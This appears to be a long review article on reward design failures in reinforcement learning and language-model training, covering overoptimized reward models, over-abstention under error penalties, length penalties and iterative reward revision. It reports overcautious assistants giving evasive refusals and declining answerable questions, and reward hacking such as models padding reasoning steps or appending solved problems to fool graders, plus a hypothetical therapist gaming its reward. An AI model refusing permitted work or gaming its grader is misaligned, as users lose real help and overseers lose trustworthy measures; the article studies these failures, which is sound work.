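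The accounts predict the same choices between two actions from the same state if the outcomes are certain. The result then depends on what the reward model can represent. The model that Marklund and colleagues analyse scores only states, so it can reward a good move only by giving a high reward to the state the move leads to. Ibarz and colleagues also left the agent's actions out of their reward model, which took only the last four screen images as input. A model that scores actions can give a low reward for waiting on the ladder and a higher one for moving on.

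Instructions to annotators may also reduce the problem. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent got into that situation. This should discourage people from rewarding what might happen next, but it can't correct a reward model that credits earlier steps for a success.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment usually starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so and then gradually extends the time. If a reward model learns to give reward for each short success, the therapist could earn more reward by repeating the first exercise than by curing the patient, who would then leave. The company could fix this behaviour once somebody noticed it, but the therapist might then start repeating another intermediate step.

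### Refreshing the reward model during training

Recent work on language models examines the problem that caused the endless rally. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that training against a fixed reward model eventually makes responses worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more labels on the original policy's responses may not prevent this. A reward model is trained to match people's choices as closely as possible on a particular set of responses. As the policy changes, it produces other responses, for which a different reward model would fit better. Training may therefore not reach the best policy, even with unlimited labels on the original policy's responses.

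One solution is to collect new choices as the policy changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and updating the language model, with a simulator making the choices. This did better than training on choices collected beforehand. A version that used the new choices to update the language model directly, without a reward model, did somewhat better than training on the fixed data but did not match the full method, so both the new choices and the reward model seem to have helped.

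Other methods update the reward model at every training step. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does this for a model that scores written critiques, because a model trained on early critiques may misjudge later ones. The method updates the model on part of the data, then uses it to score the rest.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates its reward model through self-supervised training, using the language model's own latest responses instead of new human labels. This saves people's time and keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's outputs. However, the exploits in the Atari games disappeared because new labels marked them as failures. Without such labels, a reward model that updates itself could become more confident in a mistake.

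Fresh choices don't guarantee stable training either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports that earlier methods that kept collecting feedback during training improved for a number of batches and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each update smaller, could prevent the collapse but gave worse results. The researchers instead prevented it with a small change to the rule for updating the language model, which they call an "affirmative nudge".

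## Language models that refuse, abstain or stop early

A language model can almost always decline a request, say "I don't know" or cut its reasoning short. If training penalises harmful, wrong or long answers, doing so may earn more reward than a real attempt, just as a car that crashes too often earns more by staying parked. The comparison is exact for abstaining, because designers usually give it a fixed score of zero. It is less exact for refusals, whose score depends on people's judgements, and for short answers, which may still be right.

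### Evasive assistants

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained an assistant on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), many early versions gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

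The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The assistant's replies scored near the top of the harmlessness range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. The reward model for Pong similarly lacked examples of winning shots. More comparisons of the same kind would not have filled the gap in the harmlessness data, because Anthropic had asked people to pick the more harmful of two replies. Their choices gave the model a lot of information about what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply would look like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

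*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that assistants trained this way still often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that". These replies are harmless, so people who compare replies only for harm have no reason to rate them lower. Anthropic therefore told the people testing its models to prefer the more nuanced and open reply when two were about equally harmless. Under these instructions, the older assistant's harmlessness ratings fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. A new assistant, trained to be harmless using feedback from an AI model instead of people, was "virtually never evasive".

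The instruction to prefer the more open of two harmless replies discourages refusal more safely than a flat penalty would. Suppose a good answer to a sensitive question earns 1 point, a harmful one loses 10 and a refusal gets 0. Answering has the higher expected score if the risk of harm is below 1/11, or 9 per cent. A 5-point penalty for refusing would raise that limit to 6/11, or 55 per cent, just as an idling penalty makes a car drive at higher risk. The instruction doesn't raise the limit, because a harmful reply still ranks below a refusal.

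Models also decline questions that are neither harmful nor impossible. In tests reported in *Abstain-R1* (2026), Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, declined 11.5 per cent of answerable questions and only 56.9 per cent of unanswerable ones. Adding examples to the prompt raised the refusal rate for unanswerable questions to 66.2 per cent, but also raised the rate for answerable ones to 15 per cent.

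### The confidence threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models make things up partly because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right is worth making. They repeat the argument about accuracy-based tests in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

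Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model what it is, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering has a positive expected score when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives:

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

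With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60 per cent it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

A designer can also choose the penalty λ (lambda) first and calculate the confidence threshold as λ/(1 + λ). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, deducts 4 points for an error, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80 per cent. In the terms of the parked car example, the break-even risk is 20 per cent.

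A model that abstains below the threshold is doing what the designer asked for. Abstaining becomes a failure if the model also does it on questions it would probably get right, or if the penalty for an error is much larger than the harm the error does.

### Penalties stated in the prompt

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points and that they could abstain. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90 per cent right and 10 per cent wrong averages −9.1 points per question, which is worse than the 0 it would get by always abstaining.

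*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a study in which abstention stayed nearly flat as the stated penalty for errors rose. In another, models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Adding an "Unknown" option or an explicit instruction to abstain can also affect abstention more than the size of the penalty does. A penalty that appears only in the prompt was not part of the reward used to train the model, and that reward may have favoured guessing.

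### Penalties used in training

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the reward. They trained a small model on logic puzzles in which it has to work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2 per cent wrong and abstained on about 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 per cent of the harder ones.

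With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose sharply to 97 per cent around step 80 of training, then fell to 10 per cent by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle.

Abstaining from every puzzle was not the best policy under a penalty of 20, even though that penalty requires 95 per cent confidence to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with a penalty of 10 as if errors lost 20 points, and it still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, whereas always abstaining earns 0. The same small model could therefore have learned to answer some puzzles. The fault probably lies in the learning, as with the grid agents that stayed on squares already known to be safe.

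A larger model trained on competition mathematics never stopped answering altogether. The last two columns below apply two different penalties to the published results:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

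The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34 per cent of the problems. It is the best of the three models if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but the worst if the harm and the good are equal. In the second case, a designer who chose 10 to be safe has trained a model that abstains too often.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 50 per cent. On factual questions with retrieved documents, a model's wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent, and its right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent.

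After training, another model in the study abstained on 91 per cent of a set of questions that require combining several facts, with no documents to consult. Its average score rose from −0.69 to −0.02, because wrong answers fell from 76.7 to 5.3 per cent of the questions, while correct answers fell from 7.9 to 3.6 per cent. When it answered, it was right only about 40 per cent of the time, so if anything it still answered too often.

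Training without a penalty can also cause heavy abstention. Wei and colleagues compared their penalty-based method with R-Tuning, which trains a model to imitate "I don't know" responses to questions it got wrong. On school mathematics, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3 per cent of problems, although the original model had got 83 per cent right. The model trained with the penalty abstained on 2.7 per cent.

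They also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a points, answering pays when p is above (1 + a)/2:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The middle setting did best on the study's "truthfulness" score, but that score also gives 0 for abstaining, so it favours a model trained with the same rule.

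*TIAR* (2026) objects that a single 50 per cent threshold treats all questions as equally difficult. It proposes a reward for abstaining equal to the loss the model avoids minus the gain it gives up. If the model gets a question right 20 per cent of the time, the reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. Under this formula, abstaining still beats answering only when the model's chance of being right is below 50 per cent, so the change widens the gap between the two options without moving the threshold.

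*Abstain-R1* instead penalises abstention on questions that have an answer. Without that penalty, needless refusals rose substantially and accuracy dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 led to fewer needless refusals and higher accuracy than a penalty of 0.5. This is an idling penalty, but designers can apply it only if they know in advance which questions have answers.

### Silence on questions the model can answer

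Hard questions in the training data can also teach a model to stop answering easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20 per cent chance. With a penalty of 4.5, answering pays above about 82 per cent confidence:

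| Behaviour | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.45 | −3.4 | −1.48 |
| Answer only easy questions | 0.45 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But if the model can't yet tell easy questions from hard ones reliably, any change that makes it answer less often raises its score. Its average score rises from −1.48 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement while the model stops answering.

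Once a language model almost never answers, training can do little to make it answer again. If the model answers with probability P, the reward's effect on that probability is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one in 10,000 prompts. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model should pull it back toward answering, but the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor.

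Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions, restricting the model's first word to a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 questions the model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94 to 97 per cent right. In a comparison run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model went on answering the easy ones, so the hard questions had caused the refusals.

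A larger model, trained only once, stopped answering just as quickly and did not start again for about 6,000 steps. Even before training, it had answered only 51 per cent of answerable questions when it could abstain, compared with 91 per cent without that option.

Che and colleagues built the training sets so that answering everything would lose points. In their theory, that condition is necessary for this collapse but not sufficient. Mohamadi and colleagues' model would also have lost points by answering every competition mathematics problem under a penalty of 10, but it answered about two-thirds of them. Che and colleagues did not test refusals that a model phrases in its own words.

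The training algorithm can also change the penalty the designer chose. A common method samples several answers to one question, subtracts the average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight samples abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer gets −2.65 (minus the square root of 7), whether the penalty was 1 point or 4.5. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. A model that seldom answers is therefore trained as if the penalty were 1, which favours answering when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, instead of the 82 per cent that a penalty of 4.5 would require.

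Che and colleagues' revised reward removes the option to abstain. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

A model that is right 30 per cent of the time loses least from the squared term, on average, by reporting a confidence of 0.3, so this term rewards honest reports. The first term gives the model a reason to try to answer correctly. Without it, the model would average 0.79 points by reporting 0.3, but would get a full point by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. With the first term included, the honest strategy averages 1.39 points and the deliberately wrong one still gets 1.

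The designer applies the threshold only after training, by withholding answers whose reported confidence is too low. In the smaller model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. A simple predictor estimated the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't show that the model could state its confidence in words. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model to do that, but on mathematics it scored lower than their penalty-trained models whenever errors lost points.

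### A race between skill and silence

A model may also improve fast enough to avoid abstaining on nearly every problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model that got 70 per cent of school mathematics problems right when it answered. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, a model with that accuracy loses an average of 0.2 points per answer, but it kept answering. With a penalty of 9, the average loss is 2 points, and the model ended up answering at most 3 per cent of the problems.

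In their account, the model gets better at answering during training because right answers earn points, but it also answers less and less often as long as answering loses points on average. If it becomes accurate enough for answering to gain points on average while it still answers often, it recovers. Otherwise, it eventually gives too few answers to learn from.

A separate experiment suggests that models end up more honest if they first train without a reward for unproved claims. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of rules. It got a guaranteed reward for claiming that the statement followed, even without a proof, and a larger reward for showing that it did not, but only if a program accepted the demonstration. Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as the percentage of statements that did not follow for which the model said so. Three models trained on these rewards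 from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and recovered only to between 20 and 47 per cent. Three others started from a model that had already trained without the reward for unproved claims, and they ended at 78 to 82 per cent.

Knox and colleagues suggest something similar for cars, keeping the penalty light until the driver is good. Here the designer keeps the safe option unattractive until the model is skilled enough not to need it.

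### How often leading models guess in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. It adds points for right answers, deducts points for wrong ones and gives 0 for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. Che and colleagues report that in 2025 at least 33 of the leading models tested scored below zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

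The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium effort setting, and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4 per cent. Fable 5.2, which leads on net score because it answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, guesses far more. Its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12 per cent wrong, more than half of those it doesn't answer correctly.

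OpenAI's models have improved but still guess often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the current ones for Gemini and Claude.

The hallucination rate would be a poor reward on its own, because a model could get a rate of zero by declining every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent. The net score corrects for this problem by giving credit for right answers.

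### Penalties for length

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and long reasoning takes time and money. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common reward for shortening it. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns:

1 − γL

Here L is the length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and γ is a small penalty per token, not the discount factor. The paper finds that this simple combination of the two rewards often makes models perform worse.

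An invented example shows how. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time with 4,000 tokens of reasoning and 70 per cent of the time with 1,000:

| Charge per token | 4,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.00005 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

At the highest penalty, the model gets more reward by reasoning less, even though it gives three times as many wrong answers as before. It still answers and is usually right, so it has not stalled like the parked car. Instead, it rushes because longer reasoning lowers its reward.

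A uniform length penalty can be too harsh on hard questions, which often need longer answers. If a hard problem needs 8,000 tokens, a right answer under the highest penalty earns only 0.2 points. *Think Dense, Not Long* calls this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore compares lengths only among the right answers to the same question. It also adjusts the length reward by how many of the sampled answers were right, which puts more pressure for brevity on easy questions than on hard ones.

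That reward also deducts a full point for an answer that exceeds the length limit, while a wrong answer within the limit gets 0. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem in time and a 50 per cent chance of running over. Trying to solve it then averages −0.2 points before any length reward, which is worse than the 0 for a quick wrong answer.

If a penalty on length applies to wrong answers too, a model can avoid it by giving up. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model might end its response early to limit the total penalty instead of solving the problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each token loses 0.0001, an attempt of 8,000 tokens loses 0.8 points, so stopping at once is better unless the chance of success is above 80 per cent. The robot that crashed to end its episode faced the same trade-off, as would a software agent penalised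 for every command it runs.

*Concise Reasoning* prefers discounting. A wrong answer then scores 0 no matter when the model gives it, so the model gains nothing by quitting. But discounting can also favour haste. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, the long reasoning in the table is worth 0.60 points and the short reasoning 0.63. If a problem needs very long reasoning, a right answer may earn almost nothing.

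Very short answers can have causes other than a length penalty. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) describes a small model trained on school mathematics whose responses shrank to as few as 10 tokens. One of its rewards, for giving a whole number, rose sharply as the model learned to write little except digits. In other runs, the model kept writing until it reached the length limit.

### Graders that score each step

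A process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning as well as the final answer. This gives the language model feedback on where it went wrong, but the number of steps can affect the reward.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write its whole solution as one step. The grader did not penalize steps, but the training algorithm in effect did, because it subtracted an average step reward from every step. For example, if a three-step solution and a ten-step solution each earn a total of 1 point and the average is 0.2, the first is left with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the second with 1 − 2 = −1. The model's single step was extremely long, so it used fewer steps but not less text. In another case it produced no steps at all.

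Rewarding the average step score can encourage a model to add unnecessary steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that weighted the average step score at 40 per cent and the verdict on the whole solution at 60 per cent. Both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily during training. A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75, but adding six trivial correct steps raises the average to 0.9 without fixing the mistake. A penalty for extra steps would discourage this padding but could bring back solutions with too few steps.

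Some models in the same study attempted the assigned problem, then added an easier one that was already solved, and the grader gave the whole response full marks. Two kinds of grader were giving perfect scores within 50 to 100 training steps. The researchers countered this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models in several studies produced either unnecessary steps or extremely few steps, and that neither improved accuracy. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models produced nonsensical text and needless steps, and limits both by clipping the step rewards and bounding their total.

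*Stop Summation* proposes valuing a solution by the score of its worst step instead of the sum of its step scores. A solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 is then worth 0.3, and another step scoring 0.9 adds nothing. The model can raise the value only by improving the weakest step or leaving it out. Training was still not fully stable. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores, both reward and accuracy collapsed at training step 365.

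## Revising the reward after a failed test

When a trained agent stalls, crashes or goes round in circles, its designers usually change the reward. They watch the agent, decide which term caused the problem, change that term and train again. They may change a weight, as Hao did by multiplying a robot arm's collision penalty by 25, or add a term, such as a penalty for lingering in one place. They can also measure something differently, for example by adding a rear bumper to the reversing vacuum cleaner, or change what ends the episode, for example by letting a robot carry on after a collision.

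Any of these changes can also alter how the reward ranks behaviours the designer hadn't considered, so fixing one failure can cause another.

### Four revisions of a corridor robot

An invented delivery robot has to drive 20 metres along a corridor to a door. At normal speed it covers a metre per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The designer first gives it 10 points for reaching the door and deducts 50 for a collision, which ends the episode. After each failed test, the designer makes one more change and keeps the earlier ones:

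| Change to the reward | Return from the intended trip | What the robot does instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | −8 | Stands still: 0 |
| Weight: collision penalty cut from 50 to 10 | +4 | Crawls: +6 |
| New term: 1 point lost per step | −13 | Hits a wall at once: −11 |
| Ending: a collision no longer ends the episode | −28 | Pushes past a person: −23 |
| Measurement: time counts only when the path is clear | −13 | Stands facing a wall: −1 |

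At this stage of training, the robot collides on 30 per cent of trips at normal speed. Under the first reward, driving averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 points, so the robot stands still. The designer blames the collision penalty and cuts it to 10. Driving now scores higher than standing still, but the robot drives at a fifth of normal speed, because it then collides on only 20 per cent of trips and nothing in the reward favours speed.

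The designer then deducts 1 point per step. Reaching the door now scores 10 − 20 = −10 points and a collision halfway scores −10 − 10 = −20, for an average of −13. Hitting a wall on the first step scores −11, so driving to the door would be better only if the robot collided on fewer than one trip in ten.

Next, the designer lets the episode continue after a collision, so hitting a wall no longer stops the losses. An ordinary trip averages 10 − 20 − 3 = −13 points, and the robot drives to the door. But when somebody blocks the corridor for 15 steps, waiting loses 15 points and pushing past loses 10, so the robot pushes past.

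The designer doesn't want to penalise the robot for waiting when its path is blocked, so the last revision applies the penalty only on steps when the front sensor shows a clear path. But a wall also blocks the sensor, so the robot avoids the penalty by spending one step turning towards the nearest wall and standing there for the rest of the episode.

After four revisions, the robot is standing still again. Each revision addressed the latest failure, but since the designer added a penalty for time, even a perfect trip has had a negative score. Raising the reward for arriving to 50 would bring the average trip to +27 points, while the highest-scoring of the earlier bad behaviours, pushing past somebody, would score +17. A designer who has recorded the bad episodes can score them all under each new reward without training anything. The designer can then tell whether an old failure is likely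 to return, but can't find new ones this way.

### Testing for a loophole

Some failures don't call for a new reward. Knox and colleagues propose comparing the score of the bad episode with that of a corrected one, which helps identify these cases. When the corridor robot pushes past somebody, the bad episode returns −23 and the corrected one −28, so the reward encourages pushing. Suppose the robot also weaves from side to side and takes 26 steps to reach the door. Driving straight would score 6 points higher, so the reward already discourages weaving and the robot just hasn't learned to drive straight. Adding a penalty for weaving would introduce another term that could go wrong.

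*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for the height of its torso. It always learned to stand as tall as possible, although jumping would have raised its torso higher. The reward has no loophole, since a jump scores better than standing, but the training didn't find the jump.

In other cases, the agent gets a high score for the wrong reasons. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) shows that agents trained on Pong did no better than random play when the opponent's paddle was invisible. The paddle follows the ball so closely that the agents had learned to watch it instead of the ball. The reward was not at fault, since returning the ball always scores better than missing it. After the researchers removed the opponent from the agents' observations, the agents played well in both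 versions of the game.

The loophole test compares only one pair of episodes at a time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a broader measure of how well a reward function's ranking of outcomes agrees with a person's. According to the paper, the result can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### The case against trial and error

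Knox and colleagues surveyed rewards for driving and asked the researchers how they had designed them. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or replaced terms until the car drove satisfactorily.

Knox and colleagues object that the reward defines the task, and a designer shouldn't redefine the task to suit one attempt at solving it. Revising the reward this way is also risky in practice, because a reward that works with one training algorithm, after a certain amount of training, may work badly under other conditions. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer with the final reward than they did with the trial versions, so even the designers use it in conditions they haven't tested. If they then compare several algorithms, the one they used while tuning the reward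 has an unfair advantage.

Some researchers accept trial and error for reward shaping, because shaping is part of the method for solving the task, not part of the task itself. They also accept it when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what good performance is, as long as the designer changes the reward only to match the new view.

The corridor designer's decision to stop penalizing waiting meets that condition, because the test showed that patience mattered. Cutting the collision penalty from 50 to 10 does not, because a robot's reluctance to drive isn't evidence that collisions do less harm. The cut would be acceptable as temporary shaping if the true reward kept the penalty of 50.

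### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested these objections in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They first surveyed 24 practitioners, of whom 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Their experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty.

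The true reward is 1 point for every step on which the agent is not hungry. A designer can replace it with four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues excluded sets of numbers that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each function for every setting of the training algorithm and ranked the functions by how much the agents ate.

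Rankings made with different discount factors or learning rates had almost nothing in common, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function gave 0.1 points for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents trained on it were fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but for about 13,000 with a factor of 0.99.

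Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained agents with four algorithms on 107 reward functions, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, agents averaged 232,055 fed steps out of a million under DDQN and only 107 under A2C. The researchers had chosen this case because the difference was so large, so a repeat was likely to show a smaller one. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

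They then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to solve the task. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, the best policy under 83 per cent of the submitted rewards was the correct one. When they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 47 per cent, so 53 per cent of the participants had submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout.

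One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible by itself. Drinking earns 0.3 points at nearly every step. In the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, the food can be nine steps away, so the agent reaches it without becoming thirsty only about 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). Otherwise it has to walk back, losing a point per step.

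Most participants (83 per cent) had chosen their numbers by judging how good each state was, much as the dog trainers praised each good step. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water to collect it, yet submitted a reward that gave 0.5 points for that state.

Nearly all participants (97 per cent) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true one. Many also discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on the rewards each person had tried, using three standard algorithms, and counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier one beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps in a million with any of the three. This applied to 15 of the 22 people whose results they could judge (68 per cent).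 The threshold was fairly low, but some gaps were much larger. One person abandoned a reward that averaged 138,092 fed steps with DDQN for one that averaged 1,031.

These findings come from one small task, and people who work on a reward for months may do better than people with an hour. But the task was also far simpler than driving, with only four numbers to set. Booth and colleagues advise designers to write one fixed reward that defines the task and a second one for training, which they can tune freely.

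### The skier that stopped between the flags

Published papers rarely describe the rewards that failed, but Delfosse and colleagues do. They trained an agent on the Atari game Skiing, in which a skier has to pass between pairs of flags. The game deducts points for time at every step but gives the reward for passing flags only at the end, so the agent can't easily learn which actions earned it. They added a reward at every step based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between the flags.

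This reward depended on the skier's position, so the skier could collect it at every step by standing still. Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by adding a term that rewarded downhill speed. The combined formula in their main text also uses the change in distance to the flags between steps, which is zero for a stationary skier. As printed, the formula rewards moving away from the flags, so the sign appears to be reversed. With the revised reward, their agents reached human scores, while agents trained on the game's own reward did worse than random play.

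They also revised the reward for Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so agents tended to stay there and punch. The added reward gives points for moving up and for moving along each floor toward the joey. It deducts the same amount for moving back, so the agent can't gain points by pacing back and forth. The revised agents completed the level, whereas agents trained on the original reward scored fairly well without completing it.

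### Language models that write and revise rewards

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's code and had it write 16 reward functions. Their program trained an agent on each one and recorded how every term in the reward changed during training. GPT-4 then received the best of the 16, along with its training record, and wrote 16 more. Five separate runs of five rounds each produced 400 reward functions per task. The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

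GPT-4 revised rewards in several of the ways that people do. In one example, its first reward for a robot hand turning an object gave more points when the fingertips were further from the object. A revision rewarded closeness instead. Other revisions adjusted a setting in the rotation term and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Under the printed formula, that penalty is 0.2 points just above the speed limit but 0.016 at twice the limit, so a very fast spin is penalized less than a slightly fast one. Eureka keeps whichever reward produces the best task score, so a term that works against its stated purpose can remain if the score is good.

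Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that success rates reveal little about how an agent behaves. Robots trained with rewards from systems like Eureka often reach the goal without following instructions on how to reach it. Their system has a model watch recordings of the robot, summarise what went wrong and revise the reward code.

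Other recent systems change how they search for a reward. *RF-Agent* (2026) shows the model several earlier rewards with their training records and can ask it for a reward of a totally different form. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) gives an AI agent a log of every attempt and a fixed number of training runs. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rewards for a whole task become too complex, and divides the task into short, simple stages.

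*ENPIRE* (2026) automates the measurement. People recorded a few minutes of examples in which a zip tie was or wasn't fastened, and a coding agent built a camera-based reward to tell the two apart. The agent could study its mistakes on the labelled test images, but it couldn't train on them or change how the test was scored. The test checks the measurement before a robot learns from it. However, a robot in training may find positions that fool the camera and look unlike any of the test images, just as the robot hand did when it only appeared to grasp an object.

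### Do training records help the model revise?

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can diagnose its own failed rewards. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote a reward that included 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5 per cent of the time.

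Their program trains an agent briefly on each reward and looks for warning signs. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time, it reports possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it reports that the added reward may be too weak. The model gets up to three chances to revise. The researchers tried this on several tasks and also withheld parts of the feedback on two of them:

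| Reward | Success with the locked door | Success in the key corridor |
|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Model's first draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
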